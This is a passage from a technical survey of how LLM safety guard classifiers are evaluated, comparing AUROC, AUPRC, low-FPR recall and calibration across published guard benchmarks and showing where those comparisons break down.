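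In another experiment, the models were told to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least a given percentage certain. With reasoning on and the required certainty set to 90%, recall at 1% FPR on ToxicChat rose from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Overall, both models still did better without reasoning. These gains are as large as many differences between guards, so token scores from the same model may not be comparable if the prompts differ.

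### When reasoning raises accuracy and lowers recall

Reasoning improved the accuracy of the Llama guard that Chegini and colleagues trained but made its ranking worse. It affected their hallucination detector, Lynx-8B, differently. Lynx-8B checks whether an answer is faithful to a source document, so the positive class is unfaithful answers.

| | Llama guard, no reasoning | Llama guard, reasoning | Lynx-8B, no reasoning | Lynx-8B, reasoning |
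|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.9% | 80.6% | 71.9% | 83.0% |
| AUROC | 0.884 | 0.855 | 0.843 | 0.876 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 40.0% | 13.8% | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| Recall at 3% FPR | 54.8% | 32.2% | 53.8% | 53.0% |
| Recall at 5% FPR | 62.6% | 46.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

With the Llama guard, AUROC and recall at 1% FPR are both higher without reasoning. Only accuracy is higher with reasoning, and it depends on the threshold of 0.5. On ToxicChat, for example, reasoning raised accuracy from 86.7% to 92.6% but lowered AUROC from 0.972 to 0.945. The scores without reasoning ranked the items better, so a different threshold might have removed much of the accuracy gap.

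Lynx-8B has a higher AUROC with reasoning than without it, but lower recall at 1% FPR. On average, recall is higher without reasoning at 1% and 3% FPR and higher with reasoning from 5% on, by about six percentage points at 15%. AUROC favors reasoning because the two ROC curves cross and most of the area lies to the right of the crossing.

The part of a ROC plot below 1% FPR is a strip 0.01 wide. If reasoning reduced recall throughout this strip from 40% to zero, the AUROC would fall by 0.004. A gain of half a percentage point in recall across the rest of the plot would more than offset this loss. AUROC therefore barely reflects changes in the region that Chegini and colleagues consider most important for a live service.

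In the paper's safety results, seven of the nine guards had a lower average AUROC with reasoning. The other two, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, gained 0.001 and 0.003. These results don't support the claim that reasoning generally improves AUROC, which appears in the caption to the paper's illustrative curves for Lynx-8B.

On safety data, reasoning slightly raised Qwen2.5-32B's average AUROC, from 0.879 to 0.882, but lowered its average recall at 1% FPR from 36.1% to 24.1%. The AUROC gain came entirely from WildGuardTest responses, where AUROC rose from 0.634 to 0.745. On the other eight test sets, reasoning left AUROC unchanged or lowered it. The averages combine different ROC curves, so they don't show that the curves with and without reasoning crossed on any particular test set.

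### Why reasoning can produce confident errors

To see where the high scores came from, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token and read the label probabilities. In one example, a harmless ToxicChat message started with a 9% probability of "unsafe" and ended with 99%. Averaged over all false positives, the probability rose during reasoning in every setting they plotted.

Some of that rise comes from how the items were selected. A false positive is a safe item whose final probability is at least 0.5, so its probability has to end high wherever it started. The averages don't show how often reasoning lowered a safe item's probability.

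Another part of the paper does show this for the untrained Llama-3-8B. Without reasoning, the model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items. Reasoning corrected 705 of them and created 63 new errors, leaving 453 false positives. This reduction helps accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, but recall at 1% FPR depends on how high the remaining false positives rank, and a few very confident mistakes are enough to lower it sharply.

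This happens when safe items move above unsafe ones in the ranking, or when rounding turns different scores into ties. Extreme probabilities alone don't cause it, because they can leave the order of the items unchanged. Chegini and colleagues plotted QwQ-32B's scores as log-odds, which spreads out values near 0 and 1. With reasoning, both classes had longer tails, and more safe items reached very high scores. This suggests that reasoning changed the order.

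They also averaged the scores from the modes with and without reasoning. For Qwen2.5-7B, this gave 34.3% recall at 1% FPR, slightly above the 33.5% without reasoning. For Qwen2.5-32B, it gave 33.0%, below the 36.1% without reasoning but far above the 24.1% with it. In their safety results, averaging was never much worse than the better mode, but it requires running both.

### Probabilities at zero and one

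*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports an extreme case of polarized scores. It introduces ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter guard for chatbots that handle both text and images. A small head turns the guard's internal representation of the request, the response and any image into a single probability of harm, without generating any text.

Na compares ResponseGuard with GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a reasoning guard that writes about 238 tokens before it finishes a verdict. Their F1 scores on responses were similar, at 77.3 for ResponseGuard and 76.6 for the reasoning guard. But 99.8% of the reasoning guard's verdict probabilities were at zero or one, and when the false positive rate (FPR) was limited to 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

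The comparison can't show that reasoning caused this, because the two guards also have different underlying models and training objectives, as Na acknowledges. In an earlier paper, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), Na isolated the effect of reasoning on the verdicts by training the same 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data with and without reasoning. Average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, but two models with the same F1 can still rank items very differently.

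The 99.8% leaves open whether log-odds would have kept an order that the probabilities lost. Na ran the models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. The largest bfloat16 number below 1 is about 0.996, so any probability above about 0.998, or log-odds above about 6.2, rounds to exactly 1. Items with log-odds of 7 and 12 would both score 1, although the model favored "unsafe" much more strongly for the second.

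bfloat16 is much finer near zero than near one, and it easily separates 0.001 from 0.0001. Rounding would therefore distort the ranking most at the top, which determines recall at 1% FPR.

This explanation holds only if the code also computed the probabilities in bfloat16. Many programs convert the logits to 32-bit numbers first, which moves the limit to log-odds of about 17. The paper doesn't specify which precision the code used for the probabilities, or how close to zero or one a score had to be to count toward the 99.8%. It also reports no test with log-odds.

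A large tie at the highest score could explain the drop to a tenth. Suppose 10% of the safe items share that score, so the first operating point is at 10% FPR, and the software draws a straight line to it from the bottom-left corner of the ROC plot. At 1% FPR, the line is a tenth of the way along, so it gives a tenth of the recall at that operating point. This is only a guess, since ranking errors could produce the same figure.

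An evaluator could easily test whether arithmetic caused the loss of recall by scoring each item as the unsafe label's logit minus the safe label's logit. If recall recovered, arithmetic was the cause. Otherwise, the guard had ranked some safe items above most of the unsafe ones, and rescaling can't fix that. A few items might still tie under the new score, because bfloat16 logits between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart.

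### Adding up the outputs that contain a label

The methods so far use the probability of a label at one point in one output. Praharaj and Kasundra (2025), in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, tested what an evaluator gains by considering other outputs the guard could have produced. They wanted a score for each of Llama Guard's harm categories, which have codes such as S1 and S3.

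They compared three probabilities for a category C, given an input x. The conditional probability is the probability of the category's token at its place in the output, after all the tokens before it. The joint probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens up to and including that one. The marginal probability adds up the probabilities of all the complete outputs T that contain the category anywhere:

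$$P(C \mid x) = \sum_{T \text{ contains } C} P(T \mid x)$$

Suppose a guard outputs "unsafe" with probability 0.8. The first code after it is S1 with probability 0.6 or S3 with probability 0.4. After S1, the guard adds S3 with probability 0.3. After S3, it always stops. If the guard picks the most probable token at each step, it outputs "unsafe" and S1.

| | S1 | S3 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.60 | no score |
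| Joint | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | no score |
| Marginal | 0.48 | 0.8 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.46 |

The two categories are almost equally likely to appear, but the first two methods have no number for S3 because it isn't in the output. An evaluator would presumably give it a zero, along with every other missing category.

There are too many possible outputs to add up all their probabilities, so Praharaj and Kasundra searched only the more probable branches, limited the length of each output and dropped paths whose probability fell below one in ten million. They tested two versions of Llama Guard and an ordinary Llama model on a synthetic dataset and on BeaverTails. The AUROCs are averages over harm categories.

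| Model | Dataset | Conditional | Joint | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | synthetic | 0.756 | 0.754 | 0.824 |
| Llama Guard 2 | BeaverTails | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.705 |
| Llama Guard 3 | synthetic | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.906 |
| Llama Guard 3 | BeaverTails | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.805 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | synthetic | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.934 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | BeaverTails | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0.809 |

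The marginal probability gave a higher AUROC every time, by as much as 0.165. F1 improved less, rising from 0.418 to 0.449 for Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails. Much of the gain in AUROC probably comes from giving different scores to categories that would otherwise tie at zero.

These AUROCs measure how well the score separates items in a category from items outside it, not how well it separates unsafe items from safe ones. The synthetic dataset couldn't test the latter because each of its roughly 2,300 items violates at least two categories. Language models also wrote the items and checked their labels, so real harmful content may be harder to classify.

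The three methods give the same number for Llama Guard's overall verdict. "Unsafe" is the first token of every output that lists a category, so its probability already includes all the possible continuations.

A guard that reasons first is different. Its label probability depends on the reasoning r that it happened to write, and the marginal probability would average over everything it could have written:

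$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(\text{unsafe} \mid x, r)$$

An evaluator can generate several chains of reasoning for each item and average the label probabilities to get a score. This may not help much with a guard like GuardReasoner-VL-3B, whose label probabilities are mostly close to zero or one. When Na regenerated its reasoning, only 2.5% of text verdicts and 7.8% of image verdicts changed, so the average would stay close to zero or one for most items.

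### Stated confidence near the top of the scale

The evidence on stated confidence is broader in question answering than in safety classification. The positive class there is a correct answer, so AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. These figures show how models use a confidence scale, but they don't directly measure how well a guard detects unsafe content.

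Most models use only the top of the confidence scale. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, analyzed stated confidence from 33 models on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each. The median model gave 90 or more out of 100 on 91% of the questions. Gemma 3 1B gave exactly 100 on 96% of them, and its AUROC was 0.498, no better than guessing. But the average AUROC across the models was 0.697 and the best was 0.806, so scores clustered near the top can still be informative.

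In a guard, the same pattern would produce two clusters of unsafe scores, one for each verdict. If the guard always reported a confidence of 95, its scores would rank the items no better than its verdicts alone.

Some of the confidence values may not come from the model. In Cacioli's data, 980 of the 1,500 values for GPT-oss-120B were a default of 50 that the software inserted when it couldn't find a number. The analysis excludes these defaults. Including them would have made the model look as if it were often unsure.

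Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that the prompt can change which kind of score looks better. They kept each model's answer, stated confidence and correctness label fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they read the answer's token probabilities. Across five models and four datasets, the token score's average AUROC was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both cases, higher than the token score after the bare question but lower than it after the original prompt.

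The effect may be smaller for guards, which choose between fixed labels. When Kim and Kang had models pick a lettered option instead of writing an answer, the AUROC gap between the two scores changed by only 0.043 on average, and the same score always remained better. They also found that stated confidence depends on wording. On a trivia dataset, confidence in a correct answer averaged 0.114 higher when they supplied the dataset's main form of the answer than with the first alternative on its list.

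Averaging over the wrong tokens can also lower the AUROC of a token score. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) got an AUROC of 0.80 from a 2-billion-parameter model by averaging log-probabilities over only the answer's tokens. When they averaged over the whole output, including its formatting and a longer explanation, the AUROC fell to 0.64. The model's stated confidence took just eight values across 10,705 answers and ranked them only slightly better than chance.

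Stated confidence can be made less coarse if token probabilities are available. When a model writes "95", it also assigns probabilities to other digits in both places. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses these probabilities to turn the written number into a continuous score. With Qwen3-32B, the share of scores on the five most common values dropped from 92% to 1%.

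The new score's AUROC was only 0.9 percentage points higher than that of plain stated confidence, which fits the earlier calculation that heavy ties may lower AUROC only slightly. The new score beat the token score from the class label by 4.7 points, so plain stated confidence beat that token score by 3.8 points. Chegini and colleagues' result for QwQ-32B at 1% FPR therefore doesn't show that token scores generally have the higher AUROC.

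## What published comparisons of guards report

The experiments so far compared different scores from the same model. Published comparisons cover different models, and often different kinds of score too, because guards don't all return the same kind of output. Some evaluators leave out guards that give no probability, and others compare only verdicts. At least one published AUROC column seems to have been computed from verdicts alone.

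### Llama Guard and its baselines

In December 2023, Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with four other systems using AUPRC. Two of the four, OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective API, return a probability for each harm category, and the researchers used the highest as the overall score. For Llama Guard, they used the probability of its first token.

| | Own test set, prompts | Own test set, responses | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
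|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's service | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective API | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

The large gaps in the first two columns arise partly because Llama Guard's training data came from the same collection as the test data and followed the same harm definitions. On OpenAI's dataset, which guard scored higher depended on Llama Guard's prompt. OpenAI's service had an AUPRC of 0.856, while Llama Guard's was 0.837 with its own harm categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 with descriptions and a few examples added.

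The other two systems were Azure's content safety service, which returned a severity level from 0 to 6 for each category, and GPT-4, which was prompted to act as a guard. Neither gave a probability, so Inan and colleagues considered AUPRC infeasible for both and compared them with Llama Guard on precision, recall and F1.

Omitting AUPRC made sense for GPT-4, which gave only bare verdicts. But AUPRC needs only ordered outputs, and Azure's severity levels are ordered, so its six possible thresholds would have produced a coarse curve. Inan and colleagues tried all six and kept the one with the highest average precision on each dataset. Choosing the threshold on the test data gives Azure a small advantage in the F1 comparison.

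Their results for separate harm categories are harder to interpret. For Llama Guard, items that violated a different category counted as negatives. For the two services, Inan and colleagues dropped those items and warn that this can make the services look better. Dropping them also changes the AUPRC of random scores, which equals the share of positives. Of the 13,997 prompts they annotated, 166 were about guns and illegal weapons and 7,228 were safe. If the test portion had the same mix, random scores would have an AUPRC of about 0.012 under Llama Guard's rule and 0.022 under the services' rule.

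The share of positives also differs between categories, so random scores would get about 0.35 for prompts about criminal planning and about 0.04 for sexual content. OpenAI's service got 0.596 for criminal planning and 0.231 for sexual content, so its result for sexual content is a larger multiple of chance.

Before fine-tuning, Llama 2, the model underlying Llama Guard, gave only malformed answers on ToxicChat, so Inan and colleagues set its AUPRC to zero rather than measuring it. Assigning every prompt the same score would have given an AUPRC of about 0.07. They could also have computed a score from the model's token probabilities.

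### OpenAI's jailbreak table

The results for OpenAI's jailbreak check include AUROC as well as the precision and recall figures discussed earlier. All four models in the table use stated confidence. Because half of the conversations are attacks, the published precision gives the false positive rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \text{recall} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

For gpt-5-mini, precision is 0.832 at a recall of at least 0.95, so the false positive rate (FPR) is at least 0.95 × 0.168/0.832, or 0.192. Verdicts from that threshold alone would have an AUROC of at least (0.95 + 0.808)/2 = 0.879. The table shows the same calculation for each model. For gpt-4.1 and gpt-5, the calculation assumes that the precision and the recall at 1% FPR came from the same threshold.

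| Model | AUROC reported by OpenAI | Recall at one threshold | FPR at that threshold | Area from its verdicts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 1.000 |
| gpt-5 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.007 | 0.995 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.928 | at least 0.90 | at least 0.030 | at least 0.935 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.813 | at least 0.95 | at least 0.192 | at least 0.879 |

The verdicts of gpt-4.1 and gpt-5 are almost always right, and the confidence scores add practically nothing to them. The two mini models appear to use few distinct confidence values, but this is only inferred from the precision figures, since OpenAI's page doesn't list the scores. The evidence is stronger for gpt-4.1-mini, because its precision falls more abruptly between 90% and 95% recall than it normally would with fine-grained scores.

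gpt-5-mini's equal precision at all three recall targets could also come from fine-grained scores, if the software reports the best precision among all thresholds that reach a target.

Ties can't be the whole explanation, because both mini models have reported AUROCs below the area computed from their verdicts alone. Splitting a tied group lowers the area only if the new order within the group is worse than chance. If gpt-5-mini's AUROC is 0.813, then among conversations above the threshold, an attack outranks a benign conversation at most about a quarter of the time.

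One possible reason is that gpt-5-mini was more confident about its false alarms than about real attacks. Another is that the software ranked conversations by the `confidence` field without checking `flagged`, and so treated confidence in the verdict as a score for how unsafe the conversation was. OpenAI's documentation page *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* describes a benchmark mode that computes ROC AUC and precision at recall thresholds, but doesn't specify which field supplies the score. The tool saves a results file for each model, so someone who reran the benchmark could probably find out.

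The choice of conversations may also raise these AUROCs. About 75% of the attacks in OpenAI's pool come from one collection, Red Queen, and the rest from two others. The benign conversations started as prompts labeled neither harmful nor adversarial in WildGuardMix, the dataset made for WildGuard. gpt-4.1 then expanded each prompt into a five-turn dialogue.

Attacks and benign conversations therefore differ in origin and style as well as intent, so part of a model's AUROC may come from telling the sources apart. The benign half also seems to lack hard cases, such as innocent role-play that resembles a jailbreak. gpt-4.1, which wrote the benign conversations, has the highest AUROC. That may be a coincidence, since gpt-5 scores nearly as high, but benign conversations that gpt-4.1 didn't write would be a better test.

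### Calibration across guards

AUROC can't detect poor calibration, so some studies measure calibration separately. The 2024 study by Liu and colleagues covered nine guards and twelve benchmarks, and used the two-label softmax for every guard. It left out commercial moderation services because their scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability". That is a good reason to exclude them from a calibration table, but their scores could still be used to compute AUROC.

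Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts on WildGuard's test prompts with a confidence of 90% to 100%. The expected calibration error (ECE) varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's ECE was 5.0% on XSTest and 33.8% on OpenAI Moderation. ECE also varied with the chatbot that wrote the answers. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from Solar.

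Liu and colleagues also tried to recalibrate the guards' probabilities. Temperature scaling worked better for responses and contextual calibration for prompts. Contextual calibration estimates a guard's bias toward one label, usually from an input with no content, and removes it. In its usual form, it shifts every item's log-odds by the same amount, so it can change many verdicts but doesn't change the AUROC.

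A newer comparison comes from Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, which introduces LLaDA-Guard. Instead of predicting a label from the text, this guard estimates how likely the text is under each label. It hides random parts of the text, measures how well it can restore them when told that the text is safe or unsafe, and takes the difference:

$$s(x) = \log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe})$$

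If safe and unsafe items are equally common, applying the sigmoid to *s* gives the probability that the text is unsafe. This is another confidence source. Like a token score, it is higher when the text is more likely to be unsafe, and it can take practically any value.

The table shows averages, in percent, for some of the guards in the comparison. The AUPRC and F1 averages cover six datasets. The ECE averages cover the same six and a seventh that contains only harmless prompts.

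| Guard | AUPRC | F1 at 0.5 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.06 | 82.75 | 13.84 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.73 | 84.83 | 10.91 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.66 | 84.91 | 8.75 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.34 | 78.05 | 9.51 |

Of these four guards, Qwen3Guard ranks items best but has the worst calibration. Without the harmless prompts, its average ECE would be 12.2%, still well above LLaDA-Guard's 7.7%. Llama Guard 3 has the lowest AUPRC in the table but better calibration than Qwen3Guard or WildGuard. Anyone who needs a score of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of harm can't choose a guard by AUPRC or AUROC alone.

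A guard can also rank responses well but classify them poorly at its default threshold. On SafeRLHF, where about half the responses are unsafe, ShieldGemma 2B had an AUPRC of 90.94% but an F1 of only 26.19%, apparently because few unsafe responses scored above 0.5.

Ranking measures also largely miss very confident mistakes. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) averages the negative logarithm of the probability a guard gave to the correct label. An unsafe item with an unsafe score of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the sum, and one with a score of 0.0001 adds 9.2. If both items are at the bottom of the ranking, they affect AUROC equally. Llama Guard 4 had an average NLL of 1.69, compared with 0.47 for Llama Guard 3, although their ECEs were much closer, at 12.7% and 9.5%.

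Lek and colleagues give the formula for their own guard's score but not for the other guards' scores. They ran those guards with each developer's template and recommended settings. The omission matters most for Qwen3Guard because they used its strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, so its score is presumably the sum of the "controversial" and "unsafe" probabilities.

With the same weights, LLaDA-Guard's average AUPRC on five datasets was 88.9% when it predicted the label directly and 91.6% when it compared the likelihoods of the text. The gain may be smaller for a guard trained to predict labels, because LLaDA-Guard's training used the likelihood comparison.

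ECE is no easier to carry from one paper to another. Both studies tested WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 on several datasets with the same names:

| ECE in percent | WildGuard, Liu and colleagues | WildGuard, Lek and colleagues | Llama Guard 3, Liu and colleagues | Llama Guard 3, Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 33.8 | 20.6 | 13.9 | 7.1 |
| ToxicChat | 19.8 | 8.0 | 14.5 | 7.7 |
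| XSTest | 5.0 | 3.3 | 13.9 | 7.7 |
| BeaverTails | 23.2 | 12.7 | 32.3 | 26.6 |

The second study's figures are lower in every case, often by about half. Differences in prompts, dataset versions or how the probabilities were computed could explain this, but the papers don't give enough detail to tell which.

### Calibration and ranking can favor different scores

Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark, from the Illinois Institute of Technology, measures calibration and error ranking separately. It uses AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, for error ranking. AURC is the average of the error rates among the 1%, 2%, and so on up to 100% of items with the highest verdict confidence, so a lower AURC is better. For the six general-purpose models, Hu reports calibration and AURC for both token probabilities and stated confidence.

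| Model | ECE, token | ECE, stated | AURC, token | AURC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.067 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.097 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.102 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 0.166 | 0.137 | 0.152 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.040 | 0.246 | 0.305 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.189 | 0.300 | 0.329 |

For all six models, stated confidence is better calibrated, but token probability ranks errors better. An evaluator who picked the confidence source by ECE would therefore get the worse ranking for every model. A fitted temperature can easily improve the token scores' calibration without changing their order, while recovering an order lost to ties is much harder.

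AURC can't substitute for AUROC, because it also depends on how many errors a model makes. Llama-3.1-8B flags 85% of benign items, so its AURC would be high even if it ranked its errors fairly well. AURC also measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, rather than unsafe items from safe ones. But Hu has released each model's verdict and confidence for every item, so anyone can compute AUROCs for unsafe against safe content, using the same items and a known score for each model.

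### Comparing verdicts instead

Many evaluators avoid these problems by converting every guard's answer to "safe" or "unsafe". In 2026, Artificial Analysis did this for 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. It worked in partnership with NVIDIA, which has several guards in the comparison, but says it conducted the analysis independently. The main metric is the average F1 across the three datasets, and the comparison also reports recall and specificity (one minus the false positive rate).

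Comparing only labels allows OpenAI's moderation service, guards that write JSON and guards that answer yes or no to appear in the same chart. Guards get no credit for reporting finer scores, and the results describe what a customer would see at the tested settings. Artificial Analysis also asked two gpt-oss models for a numerical score, but used only their labels in the comparison.

F1 makes the average harder to interpret because it depends on the proportion of prompts that are unsafe. A guard that catches 90% of unsafe prompts and flags 10% of safe ones would have an F1 of 0.89 on XSTest but only 0.56 on ToxicChat, where unsafe prompts are much rarer. Recall and specificity don't depend on this proportion, and their mean is the verdict-only AUROC. Verdicts alone can't show how a guard would perform at another threshold.

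*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compares 14 guards on 79,331 items. It ranks them by recall, on the grounds that missing harmful content is worse than flagging safe content. A guard that flagged every item would top this ranking with a recall of 100%. Of the 14 guards, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has the highest recall, at 84%, but it also flags 46% of safe items.

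Harsh and colleagues describe gpt-oss-safeguard as dangerously conservative because it catches only 25% of unsafe items. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard catches 77% and has an F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.38 for gpt-oss-safeguard. But Nemotron also flags about 31% of safe items, while gpt-oss-safeguard flags about 7%. An ordinary ROC curve could pass through both operating points, so the two guards might rank items equally well and differ only in their thresholds. Scores from both guards would settle this, though gpt-oss-safeguard reasons before it answers, which could make its threshold hard to adjust in practice.

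Hu found that swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reduced the share of immoral actions that OLMo-2-7B missed in one benchmark from 80% to 2%, but raised its false alarm rate from 3% to 73%. If the model's preference for a letter added the same amount to every item's log-odds, the swap would not change the AUROC. The real effect is unlikely to be that uniform, but comparing AUROCs from before and after the swap would show how much of the change was in the ranking.

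### An AUROC column made from verdicts

The appendix to the 14-guard comparison also has a column labeled "ROC-AUC", with no description of the scores used to compute it. A reader can calculate each guard's false positive rate, and the AUROC its verdicts would give, from the published recall and precision and the numbers of safe and unsafe items.

| Guard | Recall | False positive rate | Area from verdicts | Reported AUROC |
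|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 0.773 | 0.312 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| WildGuard | 0.738 | 0.332 | 0.703 | 0.703 |
| DuoGuard | 0.636 | 0.241 | 0.698 | 0.698 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.840 | 0.460 | 0.690 | 0.689 |
| GuardReasoner | 0.511 | 0.217 | 0.647 | 0.643 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.249 | 0.072 | 0.588 | 0.588 |

The last two columns agree to within 0.001 for 13 of the 14 guards and within 0.004 for GuardReasoner. AUROCs computed from continuous scores would hardly ever match this closely, so the reported AUROCs were almost certainly computed from binary verdicts. DuoGuard, for example, produces a probability for each of 12 harm categories, but its reported AUROC reflects only whether any of them exceeded 0.5.

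Harsh and colleagues count Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe, but they also report recall and precision with the label counted as safe. That gives a second operating point, with a recall of 0.468 and a false positive rate of 0.069. The ROC curve through both points has an area of about 0.77, so using all three labels would move Qwen3Guard from seventh place to first in the AUROC column. This doesn't make it the best of the 14 guards, because the others would still have only one operating point each.

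The reference labels and sources also affect the column. All the safe items come from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of web text with toxicity scores from Perspective API, and Harsh and colleagues label an item unsafe if its highest score exceeds 0.5. The other three sources supply 27% of the unsafe items. EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier, has a verdict-only AUROC of 0.62 on the full set, compared with 0.70 for WildGuard. On RealToxicityPrompts alone, EthicalEye gets 0.68 and WildGuard 0.67. EthicalEye flags 71% of the unsafe items there but only 31% in BeaverTails, so the two guards' ranking depends on where the unsafe items come from.

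## When AUROCs of different guards can be compared

The AUROC column in the 14-guard comparison at least treats every guard the same way, because all its areas come from verdicts. A column that mixes verdicts with full scores can put guards in the wrong order. Suppose a made-up Guard B scores the same nine items as Guard A, listed here in the same order:

| | Unsafe items | Safe items |
|---|---|---|
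| Guard A | 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 |
| Guard B | 0.90, 0.80, 0.45, 0.25 | 0.60, 0.42, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |

Guard B's unsafe items get 5, 5, 4 and 2 credits against the safe ones, which is 16 out of a possible 20, so its AUROC is 0.80. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags two unsafe items and one safe item, and the AUROC computed from these verdicts alone is 0.65.

| What the evaluator uses | Guard A | Guard B |
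|---|---|---|
| AUROC, full scores from both | 0.825 | 0.80 |
| AUROC, verdicts from both | 0.775 | 0.65 |
| AUROC, verdicts from A and full scores from B | 0.775 | 0.80 |
| Recall at a false positive rate of 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Guard A leads when both guards supply full scores and when both supply verdicts. If only Guard A's provider hides the scores, Guard B appears to lead. The last row avoids this problem by comparing the guards at the same false positive rate (FPR). Guard A's verdicts have an FPR of 0.20, and Guard B has the same FPR when its threshold is lowered to 0.45. Both guards then catch three of the four unsafe items.

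### Ranks or identical protocols

The case for comparing any two AUROCs is that the area depends only on the order of a guard's scores, not on their scale. Hanley and McNeil (1982) make this argument for ratings of medical images, whatever their distribution, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*.

That argument is right about scales, but it doesn't cover guards that ranked different items, were judged against different labels, or had different numbers of ties.

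The any-guardrail project is much stricter. In *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, Mozilla.ai attaches a "comparison cohort" to every score. The cohort records the dataset and its revision, the label mapping, the metric, the threshold policy and the harness (the software that ran the test). Two scores are comparable only if all of these match. For example, the project never puts results from ToxicChat revisions 1123 and 0124 in the same ranked column.

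This rule blocks many bad comparisons, though it is slightly stricter than necessary for AUROC, since the area doesn't depend on a threshold policy. It could still let some through. No field records the confidence source, so Guard A's 0.775 from verdicts and Guard B's 0.80 from full scores could end up in the same cohort. In the page's example, the harness is "published:model-card", which two developers could share even if they tested their guards with different code. On the *gpt-oss-safeguard* page, every dataset revision is "unspecified", so results from different revisions could wrongly count as matching.

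Gautam and colleagues say that safety scores from different auditing tools are not directly comparable, yet they compute AUROCs for two such tools. This is consistent because the AUROCs can be compared even if a score of 70 from one tool may correspond to 50 from the other, as long as both tools had to distinguish the same models. Several other things also have to match, but the scales do not.

### Items, labels and direction

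Both guards need to classify the same items. In Mozilla.ai's tests, gpt-oss-safeguard with the same harness flagged 10% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 44% of those in OR-Bench, another collection of harmless prompts that sound unsafe. If one guard had been tested on XSTest and an equally good one on OR-Bench, the gap in flag rates could easily have looked like a difference in quality.

The guards must also be given the same input. A guard that gets a whole conversation has more information than one that gets only the last message, and a guard that cuts off long prompts may never process the harmful part. Artificial Analysis compared guards on prompts alone, so it left the slot for the chatbot's answer empty in every template that had one.

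Guards should be compared on the same reference labels, and those labels should fit what each guard is meant to detect. If each unsafe item belongs to one harm category, the overall AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROCs for each category. Each category's AUROC is computed against the same safe items and weighted by the category's share of the unsafe items. If a guard ranks perfectly in the categories its policy covers and at chance in the rest, and 30% of the unsafe items fall outside its policy, its overall AUROC is 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85. If only 10% fall outside, its AUROC is 0.95.

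Real guards differ this much in coverage. *GuardSet-X* (2025), a benchmark built from written safety policies, tested 19 guards and found that many had F1 scores that varied widely between risk categories. Newer guards covered more kinds of risk, but some did worse on the common ones.

One remedy is to give every guard the same policy. Artificial Analysis wrote broad policies for the guards that accept one, and ShieldGemma's covered more than its four standard categories. Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and several others ran with their built-in categories, so a low score for these guards may come from a narrow policy rather than poor recognition of harm. Adding a second set of AUROCs for only the categories that all the guards cover would help. *Introducing any-guardrail*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, lists a mismatch between a guard's categories and the deployment as one reason companies find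 guards ineffective, so a customer may care more about some categories than about the average.

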